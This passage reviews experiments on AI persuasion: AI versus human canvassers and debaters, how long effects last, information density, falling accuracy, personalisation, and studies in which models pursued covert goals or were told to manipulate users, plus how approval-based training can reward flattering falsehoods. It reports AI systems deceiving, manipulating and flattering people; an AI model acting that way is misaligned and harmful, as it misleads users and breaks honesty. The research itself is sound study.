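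The human persuaders also had to work in text, a medium that suits AI. Their pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute, was much slower than speech, which canvassers normally use. The platform disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so they couldn't paste in prepared answers as a real campaigner can. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that spoken or face-to-face persuasion could turn out differently, although they cite studies in which video added little to the effect of text. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI would fare against a friend or a family doctor.

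### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

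The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude may have done anywhere from less than twice as well as the canvassers to more than ten times as well.

A more serious objection is that the sums were tiny. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations and that the paper overstates its result. By comparison, AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, whereas the participants were giving from a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that AI can affect a real choice with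 small stakes, but it is unknown whether AI would beat canvassers at persuading someone to give £36.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a petition. To count as having signed, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI's persuasion raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

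Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation behind the petition about 8 pence more from their bonus, although the AI had only argued for signing the petition. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that earned the organisation money, but this result depended on a single petition, which was about child poverty.

The petition experiments also tested whether the AI conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers calculated how much each of 15 combinations of model and instructions raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, so a combination's effect on opinions did not help predict its effect on signing. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable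 from zero.

Those correlations are uncertain because they rest on so few data points. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 data points, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

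Comparing particular strategies gives better evidence. Instructing the AI to give people information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and it raised signing mainly among people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Lin and colleagues found a similar division among American voters. The AIs changed candidate preferences mostly among supporters of the opposing candidate, while supporters of the candidate the AI argued for became more likely to say they would vote, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters.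 In Canada, the AIs had no clear overall effect on people's stated likelihood of voting.

This limits what a study can show if it measures only opinions, as most do. Ten of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled were of attitudes. Even if the opinion changes in such studies are real, a ranking based on them may not hold for actions. Chen and colleagues found Claude better than Grok at changing views on the minimum wage, but that doesn't show that Claude would be better at getting a campaign's supporters to turn out. A study of opinions can also miss effects on people who already agree, because they have little room to move on an opinion scale but a conversation may still lead them to act.

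AI outperformed human persuaders on the £1 donations as well as on opinions. But for the donation experiment, the researchers replaced the instructions that had worked best on opinions with ones that had worked on actions, so the result doesn't show that a single approach is good at both.

### How long the effects last

The best-known evidence that AI can have a lasting effect on people's beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. As Linch summarises it, people who discussed their conspiracy beliefs with GPT-4 believed them 20% less afterwards, and the reduction was still there two months later. A 20% reduction would lower a belief rating of 80 out of 100 to 64. Earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had been far less effective. The study included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether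 a patient, well-informed person would have done as well.

Later work suggests that the method doesn't inherently lead people toward the truth. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models reduced conspiracy beliefs just by getting people to reflect on how uncertain those beliefs were. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

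Political opinions have faded faster than the conspiracy result would suggest:

| What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2 months | The reduction persisted |
| Opinions on British policies, in a separate experiment with 19 models | 1 month | About half |
| Preference between Harris and Trump | 1 month | About a third |
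| Opinions on British policies, in the experiments with human experts | Usually 10 months | About a seventh |
| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The two one-month figures for political opinions are from News Central TV, and the reviewers of the voter study give the same figure of a third. The last two rows come from a September 2026 survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, which reached 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points at the time of the conversations to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

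The effect seems to decline steeply at first and then level off. If it had kept halving every month, about a thousandth of it would have been left after ten months, but the researchers found that a seventh remained. This comparison combines two different sets of participants, so it shows only roughly how the effect declines over time.

A conversation the night before an election might therefore keep most of its effect until the vote, while one held the previous winter would keep very little. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but none of these experiments tested that. The quiz gives some reason to doubt it, since both Claude and DeepSeek became less persuasive with repetition. However, people taking the quiz had reason to notice that their partner was sometimes wrong.

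### Pleasing the researcher

People in an experiment often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some give that answer to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. This was an obvious risk in the voter study because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who has to rate Harris again after hearing the case for her for six minutes may feel it is polite to raise the rating a little. A control group that talks about gardening does not remove the problem, because nobody has asked its members to change their minds.

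In several of the experiments, the full effect is hard to explain by politeness alone. In the quiz, following false advice cost people money, yet Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. People who signed a petition had to give their name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only being agreeable would not still hold the new opinion months later. That is a good reason to think some of the change was real, but only 1.9 of the 12.9 points lasted. The rest could have been real persuasion that wore off or just politeness, and the follow-up does not show which.

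Demand effects, in which participants change their answers to please the researchers, are less of a threat to the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Both groups faced a persuasion attempt and then answered the same questions, so any urge to please should have raised both results. It would favour AI only if longer and more insistent arguments make people feel more obliged to agree, which is possible. Researchers could estimate this effect by telling a random half of the participants which result they hoped for and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

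### Attention that someone has paid for

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, and they describe a 14-minute political conversation as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A reviewer of the voter study said that people who choose to chat with an AI may be unusually open to new arguments. AI's lead held up in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but all of those subgroups consisted of people who had signed up.

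Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation with it by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 does so. The average effect across all voters is 0.05 points. An advertisement that moves people by one point and reaches half of voters has an average effect of 0.5 points, ten times as much. The experiments estimate the effect on people who finish the conversation quite well, but they don't measure what share of voters would finish it.

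Despite the experimental results, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, mainly because there is so little sign of its influence in the world. This judgement reflects AI's reach as much as its skill, so it could change quickly if people began to have long political conversations with AI without being paid to.

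## What makes an AI conversation persuasive

An AI system that argues with voters can answer their objections, write quickly, draw on many facts and sometimes use information about the person it is talking to. To find out which of these changes opinions, researchers have to vary them one at a time, which takes a great many conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports three such experiments. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, many of whom took part more than once.

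Participants in the main groups talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. A computer randomly assigned the model, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much further opinions moved on a 0-to-100 scale when one feature changed.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
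|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, small open model | 3.0 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, average of leading closed models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
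| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The paper puts the advantage of conversation over a message at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, but for GPT-4o, adding 2.9 points to the message's 6.1-point effect is an increase of 48%. The advantage did not last. Among people who answered again a month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and that of the message from 6.1 to 3.0. In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, 42% of the effect remained, so the figure of about half in news reports was too high.

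*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation, even at first. GPT-4 argued against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on politics in the classroom. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, whether people read one message or had a six-turn conversation. The conversations took a few minutes at most, and the core arguments were much the same in both formats. The two studies would be consistent if conversation helps mainly by letting the AI say more.

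### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing that went into its pre-training. The line that best fits all the models is

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computing),

so each tenfold increase in computing adds 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The smallest model, a version of Qwen1.5 with half a billion weights, moved people by only 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 5,000 times as much computing, moved them by 8.7.

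Those two models belong to a group that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. Within that group, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies post-trained with their own undisclosed methods, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were both less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, though both are probably much larger.

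The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though the two are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. OpenAI has not published the model's size. On the fitted line, the same gain from size alone would take about 160 times as much computing. The comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but we can't tell which part of it made the difference because OpenAI has not published what it changed between the versions.

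### Training a system to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples to imitate. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The gain was 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Selecting each reply by its predicted effect, as described earlier, worked better. The predictions came from a reward model, which is a model used only to score another model's output. The researchers made it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of their earlier conversations. They did not change the persuading model's weights.

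| Persuading model | Shift without selection (points) | Shift with selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The paper's headline figure, that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, comes from the first row. The other models gained less, and the average gain for closed models across two experiments was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. All the candidate replies in these experiments followed the same instructions, so a reward model that could also select between persuasion strategies might increase persuasiveness more.

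When a reward model chose its replies, the 8-billion-weight Llama model was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, since a model of this size can run on a laptop. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone working only with a laptop would need cheaper substitutes for both the reward model and the conversations.

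### Facts, stories and moral appeals

Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies from research on political persuasion. These are the results from the third experiment, which used the newest models:

| Instruction | Shift compared with the simplest instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
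|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Argue as politicians do in Parliament | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Show that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, instructing the AI to use facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or by 27%. Deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out a person's views, did poorly here, although human campaigners have used it successfully on doorsteps. It may work worse for an AI because people doubt that a machine is really listening, so this result is weak evidence about human canvassers.

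The last column shows information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted these claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Instructions that produced more claims generally changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions to compare. In a broader analysis of every combination of model, training and instructions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

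Information density leaves much of the variation in persuasiveness unexplained. Models told to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the simplest instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Reply selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points that selection added on average, so the reward model must also have selected for something else.

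The later experiments with debaters and canvassers provide stronger evidence for information density. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed one version of the AI to human speed, which cut its claims per conversation from 37 to about 12 and eliminated its lead over the debaters. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by roughly half as much. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

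It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the overall effect, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The debater experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it lowered Gemini 3's from 15.9 to 13.6 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the earlier round, so GPT-5's drop is probably not due to chance.

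Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly linked to persuasion, while rebutting the person directly was linked to smaller changes. The causation may run the other way, because an AI is more likely to suggest action to someone it is already persuading and to argue with someone it is not. The rating for sources and numbers also differs from a count of claims, since many claims cite no source. But the instructions were randomly assigned, so their different effects on different models are harder to dismiss. Telling a model to use facts evidently doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

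### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims in the *Science* experiments from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Reply selection lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points. But training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

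To estimate how far a determined campaign could shift opinions, the researchers used machine learning to find the combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data that should persuade most. Conversations using these combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

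Inaccurate claims are not necessarily deceptive. The instruction to use facts called for high-quality evidence and included no direction to mislead. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material. That would be error rather than deliberate deception. A system that selects replies for persuasiveness comes closer to deception in the looser sense that requires no intent, because it produces more false claims in pursuit of another goal. The psychologist Tom Stafford compares this to what philosophers call bullshit, meaning speech chosen for its effect by someone who does not care whether it is true.

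The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether the false claims helped persuade people. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive and may have made it slightly less so. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

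In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones. If so, a system that ran out of true claims could keep gaining influence by adding false ones. To test this properly, researchers would need to give people the same number of claims, with a randomly chosen share replaced by equally plausible falsehoods.

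### Personalisation

Fears about personalised political messages grew after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election. Language models make such messages easy to write. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than untailored ones. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total.

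Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personal data in their *Science* experiments. They gave some models the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. In later experiments they added nine more details, such as age, party and trust in AI, and trained models or reward models to use them. Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect seen without personal data, and no single method added as much as one point.

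Argyle and colleagues compared a single generic message with one that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's demographic and political characteristics, and found no clear difference. Their study could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. It would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points, so the two results are consistent.

Part of the disagreement with Matz and colleagues may come from what "personalised" means, since a personality profile differs from a list of demographic facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that personalisation needs richer psychological information to work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that an earlier study of theirs, which found no benefit from personalisation, had tested only demographic attributes, one model and one way of writing the instructions. But the gain from personalisation was still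 tiny in the *Science* experiments, where the models also received people's own reasons for their views, which ought to be at least as useful in a political argument as a personality score.

Studies also differ in what they compare personalised messages with. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals that matched the reader did better than generic ones in only one of two studies, whereas appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones can therefore make personalisation look effective when the difference comes mainly from bad matches being less persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is open to this objection, because it related people's ratings of real Facebook advertisements to how closely each advertisement fitted their personality. It also measured how persuasive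 the advertisements seemed, which is easier to influence than opinions on the issue.

The best-known figure comes from debates described in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which compared GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponent, with humans who had no personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time, which is 81% better than even odds. This result includes any persuasive skill GPT-4 has without personal data, so it does not measure how much personalisation adds.

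Personalisation can help only if the same message affects different people differently. If a fact about rent control persuades tenants and landlords equally, knowing which of them is reading doesn't help. An AI can also adapt to what a person types during a conversation, so a profile may add little. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from personalising single messages either. None of these studies tested what an AI might do with months of someone's private conversations, which could reveal far more than a questionnaire.

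### Whether general ability brings persuasive power

The results for model size suggest that general ability brings some persuasive power. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive, and a very small model could hardly persuade anyone. But larger models are better at many things, so these results do not show which abilities mattered.

A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more capable in general. Reply selection made the small Llama model about 50% more persuasive without changing its weights, so the model became no better at mathematics or programming. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o also shows that a company can make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, perhaps unintentionally.

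Newer models differ in persuasiveness in ways that general ability does not obviously explain. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude was the most persuasive model on both issues and in both rounds. But GPT-5's results differed more between the two sets of instructions (9.4 points) than the best and worst models differed in the same round (6.9 points). A ranking of models by persuasiveness therefore depends partly on how the researchers wrote the instructions.

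If AI conversations persuade people largely through the number of relevant claims they contain, then the skill that useful and harmful conversations share is mostly recalling facts and explaining them quickly. Tutors and medical advisers need this skill too, so developers have good reason to keep improving it. The number of claims would also explain how models persuaded people in earlier experiments without inferring what those people believed. But a model's general knowledge does not determine how many claims it makes or whether they are true. In one of the *Science* experiments, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a much older and weaker model.

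### Is persuasion by evidence reassuring?

*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) argues that these findings are good news. The models had no secret psychological technique, and facts and arguments worked better than moral appeals or personal data. People have always persuaded each other this way, and AI mainly lets them do it with more people at once. Stafford points out that books can also be full of lies, and that societies have learned to live with them. He expects that voters will also hear from the other side, and that people will stop trusting models that often mislead them.

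Stafford acknowledges that each side might instead search for convenient facts and invent them when it finds none. He thinks this already happens without AI and that conversation, journalism and fact-checking keep it within limits. He also doubted that language models could achieve anything like superhuman persuasion. Six months later, AI beat champion debaters in text in the debater experiments, but that does not affect his argument about evidence.

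A more serious problem is that information density includes false claims as well as true ones. In the debater experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take more than an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that so many claims may overwhelm people and leave them unable to tell what matters most. Rational persuasion depends on evidence that a person can inspect and reject, and at this speed people can inspect very little of it before they have to respond.

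Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This weakens Stafford's expectation that dishonest models will lose people's trust, because people first have to notice the dishonesty. In the earlier quiz experiment, participants who confidently rejected a false answer from Claude did become more wary of it, but they had to know the right answer first.

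Whether AI leaves voters better or worse informed also depends on what it replaces. Human campaigners select and distort facts too, and in the debater experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. An accurate model can still mislead people by presenting only the facts that favour one side, and counting false claims would not detect this. Researchers could test part of Stafford's argument by letting a random half of participants pause and look things up during the conversation. If he is right, false claims should be much less persuasive in that group, while true claims should be just as persuasive.

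## Manipulative tactics and false statements

An AI that makes claims faster than anyone can check them may leave people with false beliefs, but most people would not call that manipulation unless something else were wrong too. Researchers disagree about what else is required. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a sleep supplement because the maker pays for each sale, and every fact it gives is true. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, treat the undisclosed aim as critical, since the user has not agreed to it and has no reason to suspect it. The chatbot is manipulating its users by that standard, but the standard of Akbulut and colleagues would also require it to bypass the user's reasoning, for example by exaggerating the dangers of a bad night's sleep.

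Experimenters can test the two ideas separately by giving a model either a hidden aim alone or a hidden aim with instructions to use manipulative tactics.

### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues did both with Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's own model. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The version with only a covert goal also had an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group read the one-sided information cards mentioned earlier.

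In the policy studies, participants discussed a national policy and could then sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small real bonus on their decision. In health, participants compared two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of one. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and didn't tell participants this until the end.

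The table shows how many people changed sides, moved at least halfway to the extreme of the side they already favoured, or committed money.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
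| Finance | Strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports these effects as odds ratios, where the odds of changing sides are the number of people who did so divided by the number who did not. In finance, those odds were 3.4 times as high with the model instructed to manipulate as with the cards. They were 2.1 times as high in policy and 1.4 times as high in health. The cards changed more minds in health than in the other subjects, which makes the AI's effect there look smaller. The health cards appeared as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and participants may have trusted those more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. People also found the model more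 repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

Instructing the AI to manipulate people made a detectable difference to their beliefs in three of six comparisons, one in finance and both of the health comparisons. It made no detectable difference to their actions, including signing petitions and asking for professional advice.

For the policy studies, the researchers had another language model search every reply for eight tactics:

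- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model told to use manipulative tactics used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a covert goal. Fear, guilt and hostility to an out-group were the most common tactics. The two versions changed people's minds at almost the same rate, which is the main evidence that more frequent manipulation is not necessarily more successful.

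That evidence covers only policy, because the researchers had not validated their automated judge in other areas. The instruction did change more minds in health, but nobody counted the tactics there, so it is unclear whether they were the reason. The counts are also rough, since the judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include borderline cases.

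Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt changed fewer beliefs, while those in which it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources changed more. A model may use guilt when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but committed to action more often. These comparisons pool all participants, including those who saw only the cards, so they do not show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than in another.

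### Agents with a hidden objective

In an earlier experiment, giving an AI a list of manipulative tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden objective. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 233 people were given imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

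One version of GPT-4o tried to help. A second was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring and a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second version and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. For the helpful version, the paper's results section gives 28.3%, but its abstract gives 35.8%.

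Sabour and colleagues gave their second agent a hidden objective and each participant's personality scores, and instructed it to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows only that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics, which is less alarming than their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants faced no real consequences for choosing badly.

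Few people noticed the manipulation. In the financial problems, 86.8% of those who talked to the second agent called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That share was 28.9% for the agent with the list of tactics. A company that wanted to steer its customers without their noticing might therefore do better not to give its agent such a list.

If manipulative tactics and influence are only loosely connected, software that detects manipulative tactics will predict influence poorly. Shen and colleagues tested this on 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on the AI, and others had a benevolent one. The researchers applied existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Scores for manipulative, deceptive or unethical language had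 almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness clearly correlated with belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14.

This test counted the size of a change in either direction, so a conversation that moved someone away from the AI's aim counted as much as one that moved them toward it. Still, when four language models used the transcripts to predict each person's final rating, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

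### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All these agents were pursuing someone else's goal. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined what models do when they aren't given a goal. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and ran 6,000 conversations between five models and simulated users. They told the models to be persuasive in only some of the conversations. In the others, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they examined contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same questions.

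The techniques counted in the models' replies were often harmless. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the replies and is part of any decent explanation. In conversations about mental health, more than half the replies contained encouragement, which is reasonable when somebody is struggling. Human answers relied more on negative emotion and personal stories, and only the humans used threats. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a technique's presence does not mean the message persuaded anyone.

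When instructed to persuade, the models used logic and selective framing more often and invited users to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. A model that no longer encourages people to think for themselves may be closer to manipulation than one that gives many reasons, although the audit did not test this.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and simulated users alongside their human studies, and these give a better comparison for manipulation itself. When the model was only asked to help the user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained one of the eight tactics. Giving it a covert goal raised this to 22.3%, and instructing it to manipulate raised it to 64.5%. The rates were higher than with real people, but the results suggest that a hidden goal can lead a model to use manipulative tactics without being told to.

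Models can also produce such tactics with no hidden goal in their instructions. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested models already on the market with prompts likely to draw out ten kinds of concealed influence, and human annotators found examples of all ten. One was an emotionally manipulative reply from Grok 3 to a user who described themselves as fat and had ordered a family-size pizza. The behaviour appeared in some runs of the same prompt but not others. Because the researchers chose prompts that invited it, the study does not show how often ordinary users encounter it.

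### How training on approval can reward a false answer

Developers can train a model to produce flattery or falsehoods without intending to. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his first novel is ready to send to literary agents. It isn't, because the opening chapters drag. Before training on human feedback, the model gives that answer four times out of five and tells him the book is ready the rest of the time.

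The developer shows both answers to human raters, who have not read the novel. Sixty per cent prefer the encouraging one, because it is warmer and they can't tell that it is wrong. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that matches these preferences:

share who prefer the encouraging answer = 1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is how much higher the encouraging answer scores. For a share of 60%, e^d must be 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

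Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training reaches the best balance between score and penalty,

new odds of encouragement = old odds × 1.5^(1/β),

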